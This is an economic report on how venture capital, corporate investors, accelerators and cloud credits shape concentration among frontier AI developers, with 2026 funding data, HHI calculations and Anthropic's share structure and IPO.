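# How venture capital, corporate-funded university centres and H-1B sponsorship shape who builds frontier AI

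## The three channels and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies do most of this work. The American ones include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google; most of the others are Chinese. The field is small partly because the computers cost billions of dollars. Three channels through which people and companies get money, training and permission to work may also help to keep it small: venture capital, university centres funded by technology companies, and the H-1B visa, through which American employers sponsor foreign specialists.

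### What it takes to build a frontier model

A developer needs computing, money, skilled people and ideas. Computing (often "compute") means specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that runs them. A cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, requires three to five billion dollars of capital, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. Economists usually count data as a further input. Developers can buy much of it or generate it with other models, so access to data depends largely on money and computing, though companies that own a search engine or a social network start with an advantage.

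Most of the money goes on computing. Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on the industry, broke down the spending of three developers. Computing accounts for about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, and for 57% and 62% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it comes from press reports of the company's own projections. Staff accounted for 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai.

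People and ideas are harder to price. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how they combine with computing: researchers think of improvements and write the code to test them, and computers run the tests. He borrows a simple model in which progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

where labour includes work that AI systems do. On these numbers a company that doubles its researchers and leaves its computing alone gets about 1.46 times the progress. Doubling only the computing gives about 1.37 times, and doubling both gives exactly twice. The exponents are assumptions, but the shape matters here, because it means that each input is worth more to whoever already has a lot of the other. Researchers seem to know this. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market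 for large AI models, observe that they prefer employers with the computing for cutting-edge work, that companies use access to it as a recruiting tool, and that a newcomer often has to pay a premium to lure people away from the leaders.

### Three hypotheses

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. A venture firm usually raises a fund from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, spreads it over a number of companies, and expects a few large successes to pay for the failures. The suspicion about its role in AI is that young companies cannot pay for frontier computing out of their sales and so need investors, who crowd into the few companies that already look like winners. Those companies would then buy the chips and hire the researchers, while equally able teams that investors passed over would never get to try.

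Any link in that chain could be false. The rejected teams may have been weaker, or a cloud provider or a government may have funded them instead. Venture capital might even widen the field, because without it only companies rich enough to build from their own profits could compete.

A corporate-funded university centre is a laboratory, institute or programme that depends on company money, computing or staff for a substantial part of its work. The hypothesis is that this funding steers professors towards questions that interest the company or need its computers. Their students then train on those questions, get to know the company's staff and go to work there, leaving fewer people who could build or study AI in other ways. The hypothesis fails if companies only pay for work that the professors would have done anyway, or if research in laboratories without company money has drifted in the same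 direction.

The H-1B is a temporary US work visa for graduate-level jobs. An employer must petition for a particular worker, and an annual limit of 85,000 visas covers most employers but not universities. Petitions cost money, need lawyers and can fail, so large companies may find them easier to handle than start-ups do. If so, foreign specialists will tend to join large companies, and the difficulty of finding another sponsor may keep them there. But they might choose the same employers anyway for the pay and computing resources, and small companies might sponsor as readily as large ones when the candidate is good enough. The visa also lets people into the country who could later found or join a rival, which would reduce concentration.

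### Concentration of what?

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of something. In arguments about AI, that something often shifts between money, people, research topics and control.

Venture investment, companies' capital spending and public research funding are separate statistical categories, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. Venture capital totals therefore exclude a data centre that Google builds from its own profits, but include a start-up's entire funding round, even if the start-up then spends most of the money on computing from Google.

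A country can attract fewer AI researchers and still lead in building models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly statistical survey of AI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, yet the country still produces more notable models than any other. The number of competing developers can also grow while their suppliers stay few. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers offering the best performance at one price or another rose from two to eight in three years, but it also describes chips, cloud computing and skills as strongly concentrated.

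The concentration of research topics is also distinct from the concentration of people or funding. A thousand laboratories in fifty countries could all study the same kind of language model, while a single rich company could fund work on a dozen unrelated approaches.

Control is the power to decide what a developer builds, releases or refuses to do, and those who supply the money may have little of it. A start-up can take cash from thirty investors while its founders keep most of the votes. Contracts also confer control. Korinek and Vipra note that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came with the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and they thought in 2024 that this gave Microsoft significant leverage over a company that was also becoming its competitor.

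### Two measures

The simpler measure is the four-firm share, the combined percentage share of the four largest holders. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Economic Census* has long published this figure for American industries, along with the shares of the largest 8, 20 and 50 companies. ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank that doubts the alarm over concentration, calls an industry highly concentrated when its four-firm share reaches 80%, a level it found in 42 of 889 US industries.

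The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses every holder. Square each holder's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The value is near 0 when there are many tiny holders and 10,000 (100²) when there is only one. Because shares are squared, a large holder adds far more to the value than several small ones with the same total share. This effect can be seen in two hypothetical markets where four large firms together hold 80% and twenty small firms hold 1% each.

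| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four largest firms | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 65, 5, 5, 5 |
| Shares of the twenty others | 1 each | 1 each |
| Four-firm share | 80% | 80% |
| Squares of the four largest | 400 + 400 + 400 + 400 = 1,600 | 4,225 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 4,300 |
| Squares of the twenty others | 20 | 20 |
| HHI | 1,620 | 4,320 |

The four largest firms in Market A are equal in size, while Market B has one firm much larger than the rest. The four-firm share does not reflect this difference. The HHI does, and it is easier to picture when 10,000 is divided by it, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. That number is about 6.2 for Market A and 2.3 for Market B.

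American competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. The authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Two firms with shares a and b contribute a² + b² before they merge and (a + b)² afterwards, so the merger raises the HHI by 2ab. If two of the big firms in Market A merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800, to 2,420, while the four-firm share would rise only from 80% to 81%.

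Both measures depend on what is counted. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, gives three values for the makers of frontier models: about 490, equivalent to roughly twenty equal holders, when he counts the models each organisation released in 2025; about 1,150, or roughly nine holders, when he counts usage on one platform in July 2026; and about 5,540, or fewer than two, when he groups the developers by country. None of these is wrong, but a count of releases gives minor and leading models the same weight, so it probably makes the top of the field look more open than it is. The usage figure comes from a platform that routes requests between models, which covers only part of their use.

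The 1,800 threshold comes from experience with markets for goods and services. Nobody has shown that an HHI of 1,800 among employers of AI researchers, or among research topics, marks a point where anything changes. The HHI is least suited to measuring control. Two shareholders with 51% and 49% of the votes produce an HHI of about 5,000, the same as two equal shareholders, though the larger one can win every ordinary vote.

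### Would it happen anyway?

A high HHI doesn't show what caused the concentration. Akimitsu passes on a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that concentration may rise because efficient companies win customers, and that what matters is why it rose. The effect of each of the three channels is the actual concentration of frontier development minus what it would be without that channel, at the same computing costs. Only the first quantity can be observed, so the second has to be estimated from theory, comparisons or natural experiments.

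In theory, computing costs alone would leave few developers, as Korinek and Vipra explain. Training a model is a large fixed cost that does not depend on the number of customers, while serving each extra customer is cheap. When the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size supports fewer developers. As an invented example, suppose that customers pay developers a total of $120 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and that each developer must spend $20 billion a year to keep up. At most six can survive. If the necessary spending then triples to $60 billion, the number that can survive falls to four if the market doubles to $240 billion, but rises to eight if it quadruples to $480 billion. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or expected profits will grow faster, so their argument supports a tendency towards few developers but not a particular number.

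The size of the fixed cost is still uncertain. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of a frontier training run was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027, which only a handful of companies and governments could afford. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Leading therefore costs more than the price of one run suggests. Following may be cheaper, since a company that can see what worked for the leaders can skip many of the experiments. If so, a follower should spend a larger share of its research compute budget on final runs. MiniMax did, at about 23%, but Z.ai's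 share was 12%, close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Computing costs also produce patterns that are easily mistaken for effects of the three channels. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that university groups without industrial-scale computing may be able to study smaller models or efficient methods but not to check claims about frontier systems. Academic research would therefore have shifted somewhat even if no company had ever paid for a professorship. Researchers who go where the computers are will also gather at a few employers under any visa law. Venture capital, however, could reduce concentration, because outside money can create competitors as well as deprive them of funds. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model among the top three on a leaderboard where users rate the answers.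 Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how open the field is to anyone willing to spend enough.

The test holds the cost of computing fixed, but venture capital pays for part of the demand for chips, and that demand helps set their price. If venture capital has made frontier computing more expensive, the test will understate its effect.

### Selection effects

When funders or employers choose unusual people or projects, some of the difference between those chosen and others would have existed without the money or the job. Economists call this a selection effect. Suppose that 60 of every 100 doctoral graduates from a company-funded centre go to work for large AI companies, compared with 30 of every 100 from an ordinary department nearby. The company may have picked the centre because its students were already building large models and already wanted such jobs. If 55 of the 100 would have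 gone anyway, the funding accounts for only five of the 30 extra graduates, and the other 25 reflect the company's choice of centre.

All three channels are subject to selection bias because they choose whom to support. Venture investors look for companies likely to do well, and employers sponsor the candidates they most want, so a simple comparison of the chosen with the rest tends to exaggerate the channel's effect. Comparing the same people before and after they receive funding helps a little, though the funding may arrive just as their work is changing direction. Better evidence comes from cases decided by something close to chance, such as a lottery among visa petitions or a grant that one applicant narrowly won and another narrowly lost. The two groups then start out alike, so a later difference between them is much more likely to be caused by the channel.

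## How venture capital selects a few frontier developers

Money reaches a frontier developer in several steps, and in most of these steps the people providing it have a reason to prefer whoever is already ahead. But venture capital also funds researchers to leave the leading companies and start rivals, so its net effect on concentration is less obvious than the size of the largest funding rounds suggests.

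### From a pension fund to a training run

The institutions that invest in a venture fund, known as limited partners, commit their money for about ten years. They choose the fund's managers, mostly ones with a track record, and the managers choose the start-ups. In *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, a note from the data company PitchBook, Kyle Stanford (2025) found that established American firms secured three times as much new money as newer firms in the first nine months of 2025. Funds of $500 million or more held over half of the money that American venture firms had raised but not yet invested, though they made up about 6% of the funds closed since 2018. New commitments were even more concentrated in the first quarter of 2026, when five firms raised 73.1% of the total, according to PitchBook (2026).

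Large venture funds need to invest in large funding rounds. Suppose a firm raises $10 billion, as Andreessen Horowitz was preparing to do in late 2025, and wants to triple it. If the fund owns 10% of each company when the company is sold, those companies must be worth $300 billion in total. A start-up that sells for $1 billion would be an excellent result for a small fund, but it would bring this one $100 million, a third of one percent of its $30 billion target. The partners also have limited time. To invest $10 billion in cheques of $10 million, they would have to back 1,000 companies, whereas with cheques of $500 million they would need only 20. Stanford estimates that around 80% of venture investments return no more than the original sum and that fewer than 5% return twenty times or more, so a fund can lose more by missing a rare, very successful company than by overpaying for it.

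Investors in a very late round cannot make twenty times their money, since a company valued at $965 billion would have to reach $19 trillion. But the round lets a fund invest billions at once in a company that is unlikely to disappear and may soon list its shares. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* describes how venture firms now pitch limited partners on access to the leading labs, whereas they used to pitch their skill at picking companies. The resulting concentration is unplanned. Darius Craton, who helps funds raise money, told S&P Global (2026) that each firm decides alone, so an institution that wanted 10% of its money in one company can end up with 15% or 20% there, spread over several funds.

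Venture firms rarely give a start-up all the money it will need up front. They invest in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), and in each round the company sells new shares at a newly negotiated price. This protects investors, who can stop investing when results disappoint, but it also means that the company must show progress every year or two. For a frontier developer, that means a better model, or revenue from one, while training costs grow 2.4-fold a year by Cottier and colleagues' estimate.

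Valuations have been rising at about that pace. *Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026), another PitchBook study, reports on unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion. The median AI unicorn that raised money in the first half of 2026 did so at 2.4 times its previous valuation, which was less than a year old. The two numbers match partly by luck. Still, a developer whose valuation grows at the median rate can just about pay for its next training run by selling the same share of itself each year, while one whose valuation grows more slowly has to sell a larger share or train a smaller model.

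Leading developers also give up less ownership for the money they raise. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, selling about 6.7% of the company. A month later Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj set up to build AI for the physical world, raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion, selling about 29%. Anthropic can spend its money on computing power, train a better model and negotiate the next round from a stronger position.

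The loop can stall. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut the plan to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early December it had about $11 billion of that, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). A PitchBook ranking also suggests that scale and scarcity drive these valuations more than business quality does. Granda and colleagues graded 18 of the largest private companies on criteria such as revenue quality and efficient use of capital, and Anthropic came 11th and OpenAI 15th. The model builders lost most of their points because they rent so much of their computing. PitchBook chose the criteria and weights, so the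 ranking reflects one firm's judgement.

### Counting the money of 2026

Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding, puts world venture funding in the first quarter of 2026 at about $300 billion. AI companies raised roughly $242 billion of it, or about 80%, up from 53% a year earlier, according to insights4vc's *AI Captured 80% of Global Venture Funding*. Four companies raised $188 billion between them: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google.

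Firms that count venture capital collect funding rounds from announcements, filings and investors. They don't always agree on which rounds qualify, when each one closed or which companies to label as AI. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Hits Record Highs in Q1 2026 as AI Dominance Continues* gives the count by CB Insights, a rival database, and KPMG (2026) gives a third count.

| First quarter of 2026, $ billion | Crunchbase | CB Insights | KPMG |
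|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 300 | 285.5 | 330.9 |
| OpenAI | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Anthropic | 30 | 30 | 30.6 |
| xAI | 20 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Waymo | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Share of the four companies | 62.7% | 61.5% | 57.0% |

Crunchbase and CB Insights differ by $14.5 billion in total and by $12.5 billion on xAI alone. Press reports in late 2025 described xAI's planned financing as about $7.5 billion in equity and $12.5 billion in debt, so CB Insights probably counted only the equity. That would explain most of the total gap, but the databases also differ on the number of deals, so other differences may be cancelling each other out.

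AlgeriaTech's *What the Crunchbase numbers actually show* gives the four companies' share as 65%, but $188 billion is about 63% of $300 billion. Rounding can't explain the difference, since a 65% share would need a world total of about $289 billion. The four companies took more than half on any of the three counts.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of venture funding in the first half of the year depends more on whether it is measured against the American or the world total than on which database is used. OpenAI's round and Anthropic's two rounds come to $217 billion. That is 53% of the American total of $412.7 billion in SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), but 43% of the world total of $510 billion that Riley (2026) reported in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*. Axios, citing PitchBook, puts the two companies' share of American venture money at over 60%. Sixty percent of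 $412.7 billion is about $248 billion, so the Axios figure must include money beyond these three rounds or use a smaller total.

World venture funding fell to $159 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and AI companies received $102 billion of it, or 64%, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). KPMG put the total at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but they received only about a third of the money. The two largest rounds, for the data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, were $5 billion each.

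Small changes in these shares mean little because the databases keep adding deals from earlier periods. Crunchbase first put AI at 46% of funding in the third quarter of 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025). It now puts the share at about 50%.

### Without the largest rounds

Most venture money goes into very few deals. Granda and colleagues found that unicorns raised $396.1 billion in 444 rounds in the first half of 2026. That was 70.7% of the world's venture money and 2.4% of its deals. In all of 2021, the previous record year, unicorns raised less money in 1,894 rounds. The number of investors in such rounds has fallen as well, to 995 in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of the 2021 peak.

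Without OpenAI's round, AI's share of venture funding in Crunchbase's first-quarter data drops from 81% to 67%. Without all four giant rounds, it drops to 48%, or $54 billion of the remaining $112 billion. American venture funding would still have set a record without OpenAI, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026).

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index changes even more. If each company's share of the quarter's funding is treated as its market share, the index for the first quarter is a little over 1,800, around the level that American authorities call highly concentrated. OpenAI alone contributes about 1,650 points. In the third quarter no company had more than 3.1% of the money, so the index cannot have been above about 315. It fell because OpenAI and Anthropic raised little or no venture money that quarter, not because frontier development became that much more open in six months.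 Companies raise money in lumps and spend it over years, so a running total is more informative. By the end of June OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in venture capital and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook (2026). Together they had raised nearly as much as the $320 billion that all American start-ups raised in 2025, according to NVCA (2026), the venture industry's trade association.

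It is unclear whether the largest rounds reduced funding for other start-ups. The $112 billion left after the four rounds is about as much as companies worldwide raised in the first quarter of 2025, when the total included $40 billion for OpenAI. According to Stanford, the four largest American deals of 2025 probably took little from other start-ups, since much of the money came from large technology companies that would not otherwise have spent it on venture deals. The evidence that large rounds did reduce funding for others is the number of deals, which was flat in the United States in 2025 but fell 23% worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Small deals often reach the databases late, so that fall may shrink. Fewer start-ups seem to be getting funded, but most would never have trained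 a frontier model. Data on teams that could have built one but failed to raise the money would be more useful, but no database lists them.

### Paying researchers to leave

Anthropic is the best example of venture capital adding a competitor. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They had no existing business, such as a search engine or social network, to pay for computing, but money from outside investors let them build a rival to OpenAI without first selling their company to a larger one. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, did much the same with xAI in 2023. His company SpaceX has since bought xAI in a deal that Granda and colleagues value at $250 billion, so xAI still competes but is no longer an independent start-up.

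Investors have kept funding companies started by people who leave established AI developers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and raised another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. Reflection AI, founded by Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou after they left Google DeepMind, raised $2 billion in October 2025. Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. He thinks language models are the wrong route, so AMI Labs adds a different approach to the field as well as another developer. Prometheus is a less clear example because its founder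 is a billionaire, but it had raised over $18 billion within seven months of its launch.

These are enormous sums for companies with little to sell, but a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors costs three to five billion dollars. Safe Superintelligence's latest round would pay for one cluster, but the rounds at Thinking Machines and Reflection would not. A new lab can rent computing power instead, but then it has to raise money again sooner.

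Of the newer labs, only Anthropic and xAI have reached the frontier so far, and both started when training a leading model was cheaper. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a leading training run in 2026 costs about eighty times as much as one in 2021. Thinking Machines began more modestly, with a service for adapting models that others had already trained. Larger companies have also hired founders away from the new labs. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta a few months later. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two more of Thinking Machines' founders, returned to OpenAI. A start-up can offer shares to match a large salary, but it is harder for it to match a larger company's computing power.

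Half of all the capital invested in the third quarter of 2026 still went to companies founded in 2022 or later, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more, five were about four years old or younger. Some of the eight build data centres, so not all of this money pays for new models.

### Whether money buys control

Investors who put tens of billions into a company might expect to run it. At Anthropic they can't. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out its five classes of shares. These four decide most of who controls it:

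| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

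Any four of the seven founders can therefore decide almost every ordinary shareholder vote, however many Class A shares exist and whoever owns them. They can give away most of their own shares without losing that power. If the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The power lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company.

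The trust is a separate check, because its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose most of the directors, whatever the founders want. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

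Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Founders can ask for these terms when investors compete to get in, and that competition is fiercest for the leading companies. At Anthropic, the crowding that concentrated the money also seems to have left investors with less say.

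Investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next round. That threat is weak for now, because Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's reading. He also puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times as much. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Unless revenue grows fast enough to cover these bills, the founders will need investors again and will have to offer them something they want.

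### From venture funds to the stock exchange

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in a first sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which ranks SpaceX second with the $75 billion it raised in June. Granda and colleagues give $86 billion for SpaceX. Including the extra 15% of shares that underwriters can usually sell would bring $75 billion to about $86 billion, so the record may depend on whether those shares count. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

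A stock market listing gives the leading developers access to far more money than venture funds hold. Anthropic raised about half as much in its listing as all the world's start-ups had raised in the third quarter. It set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Many more people can now own part of a frontier developer, but without real control over it. Venture statistics will not include money Anthropic raises this way, so they may show falling concentration in the next few years only because the largest companies have left the sample.

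Listed shares also make it easier to buy other companies. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, and four days later it agreed to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that builds its own models, for $60 billion in stock. A private company can also pay in shares, but the seller has to trust a price that wasn't set by public trading.

Some of the money will go to possible competitors. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and people who no longer need a salary can start a lab or invest in one. Institutions also get cash back, and they will probably commit much of it to new funds run by the managers who held the winners. SpaceX produced 94.9% of the value that investors realised from unicorns in the second quarter of 2026, so funds without SpaceX shares gained little from a record quarter.

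Public investors can lose patience. SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price about a month after listing. Among 290 unicorns that went public since 2016, Granda and colleagues found that only 27.3% had beaten a world share index after 180 days. OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027. A long slump in Anthropic's or SpaceX's shares would make it harder for later companies to go public. Venture firms that rely on listings to recover their money would then pay less for stakes in the newest labs.

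## Incubators, cloud credits and corporate investors

Venture funds invest for profit, but other backers of AI start-ups often also want to sell the companies computing power, see their technology early or hire their staff. Their support ranges from free computing for a two-person company to Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI, and it often ties the recipient to a supplier.

### From application to demonstration day

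An accelerator is a programme that gives very young companies small sums, advice and contacts, usually in return for shares. An incubator does much the same, often with no fixed end date. Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator, takes in several groups of companies a year. Founders apply online, sometimes with little more than an idea, and the partners interview the teams they like and accept a small fraction of them. For about three months the founders build their product and try to sell it, with the partners' advice. The whole group then pitches to investors on a demonstration day. Investors have to decide quickly because others are looking at the same companies.

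Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal* sets out the current terms. Y Combinator invests $500,000 in every company and commits the money on the day it accepts them. It uses two SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), which Y Combinator's *The SAFE* describes as the standard way for start-ups to raise money. The investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company first sells shares at a negotiated price. The first $125,000 buys 7% of the company. The other $375,000 has no fixed price and converts on the best terms the company gives any later SAFE investor. If the next SAFEs value the company at $15 million, the $375,000 becomes 2.5% and Y Combinator holds 9.5%, before the new shares dilute everyone. It can also buy into later rounds to maintain its stake, and Nathoo reports that it has often invested millions more in a company this way.

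Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, found that the median start-up raising $500,000 in 2025 sold a 7% stake. Y Combinator takes 7% for just the first quarter of its money, plus a further stake for the rest. In Nathoo's example, the founders give up 2.5 percentage points more than Walker's median, which is roughly what they exchange for Y Combinator's advice, contacts and name. Y Combinator originally invested much less, about $20,000 for 6%, according to Ralston (2020) in *A New Standard Deal*.

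Even $500,000 is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Each graphics processor in a frontier cluster costs $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the building and networks, so the whole investment would buy only 10 to 17 of them. Most companies in Y Combinator's recent groups sell AI products, but they generally build them on models that others have trained and pay by usage. They can buy access from the developer or through a cloud provider's catalogue. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the example of DoorDash, a delivery company that runs a voice assistant on models from Amazon's catalogue. An accelerator can easily fund a company that builds on existing models or trains a small one for a narrow job.

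Accelerators therefore mostly create customers for the frontier developers. These customers add to the developers' revenue, but those that can switch between models also keep the developers competing on price. A few grow large enough to train models themselves, as Cursor did before SpaceX agreed to buy it.

Because accelerators reject most applicants, studies of their results have to account for selection effects. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee (2018) compared companies that scored just above and just below the cut-offs for Start-Up Chile, a government-backed accelerator. Cash and office space alone had no measurable effect on the companies' performance, but cash combined with a mentoring programme improved it. Sandy Yu (2020) compared American companies that had attended accelerators with similar companies that had not. The accelerator companies raised less money and closed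 earlier and more often. Yu interprets this as founders finding out sooner that an idea won't work. Neither study is much evidence about frontier developers, because they need billions of dollars and the companies studied needed thousands or millions.

### Cloud credits and the cost of leaving

Cloud credits are prepaid computing time that a start-up can spend only with the company that grants it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google grant them directly and through accelerators. A grant costs the provider less than its face value, especially if the machines would otherwise be idle. AI developers have started to grant credits too. In 2026 OpenAI offered each company in Y Combinator's spring group $2 million of credits for its models in return for shares, four times what the accelerator invests.

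The credits affect how engineers build the product. A young company needs a database, file storage, a login system and access to AI models, and its engineers choose the versions that the credits cover. These services work a little differently at each provider, so the start-up's code gradually comes to depend on one cloud. Chips can increase that dependence. At the time of the FTC study, customers could only rent the AI chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design, and only in the designer's own cloud. Software written for Nvidia's chips is easier to move because most clouds rent them out, but it makes the company dependent on Nvidia.

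When the credits run out, the start-up has to pay for its computing. The provider may offer a discount if the start-up commits to spending a certain amount. FTC staff note that Google advertised about 56% off some AI computing for a three-year commitment. The start-up pays less per hour but has to keep paying even if it finds a better supplier.

An invented example shows when leaving is worthwhile.

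| Illustrative start-up | |
|---|---|
| Credits granted | $300,000 |
| Use in months 1 to 10 | $15,000 a month |
| Use from month 11 | $30,000 a month |
| Credits run out | End of month 15 |
| Rival cloud's price for the same use | $24,000 a month |
| Two engineers for three months, to rewrite and test the code | $120,000 |
| Moving the data and running both systems during the change | $30,000 |
| Total cost of switching | $150,000 |

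Switching saves $6,000 a month, so the company needs 25 months to recover the $150,000. If it has enough cash for only 18 months, it will stay. The grant therefore lets the first provider charge up to $8,333 a month more than the rival ($150,000 ÷ 18) before the company would save money by switching within those 18 months.

The rival can undo this by offering $150,000 of its own credits, which would cover the whole cost of the move. Credits therefore do least to lock in start-ups when several providers want their business. Engineers can also make leaving less expensive by using portable software from the start, but a company with three months until demo day may not have time to do this.

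### Who paid for OpenAI's largest round

At the frontier, cloud providers and chip makers invest cash in the start-ups they supply. An operating company that buys shares in a start-up is called a corporate investor. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced in February that it had raised $110 billion: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the same amounts for the three investors.

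| Investor | Committed, $ billion | Share of the round | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50 | 41.0% | 15 at the start, the other 35 by August 2026 |
| Nvidia | 30 | 24.6% | Last 10 by October 2026 |
| SoftBank | 30 | 24.6% | Three instalments, the last by October 2026 |
| All others | 12 | 9.8% | |

The last row includes Microsoft, whose contribution OpenAI did not disclose, and many venture firms and asset managers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) put the venture investors' part at about $10 billion a week before the round closed. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks (OpenAI, 2026). Together, these sums exceed the row's $12 billion, so they probably overlap or one of them is rounded up.

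The Information pointed out when the round closed that the $122 billion consisted of promises. Amazon owed its last $35 billion only if OpenAI listed its shares or reached an undisclosed milestone, according to GeekWire, and the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028. This gave Amazon some of the protection that venture firms get by investing in stages. OpenAI still has not listed, but Amazon has since paid the $35 billion. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that it paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion soon after. The filing does not name the milestone. Nvidia and SoftBank had each paid their final $10 billion by October, according to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information.

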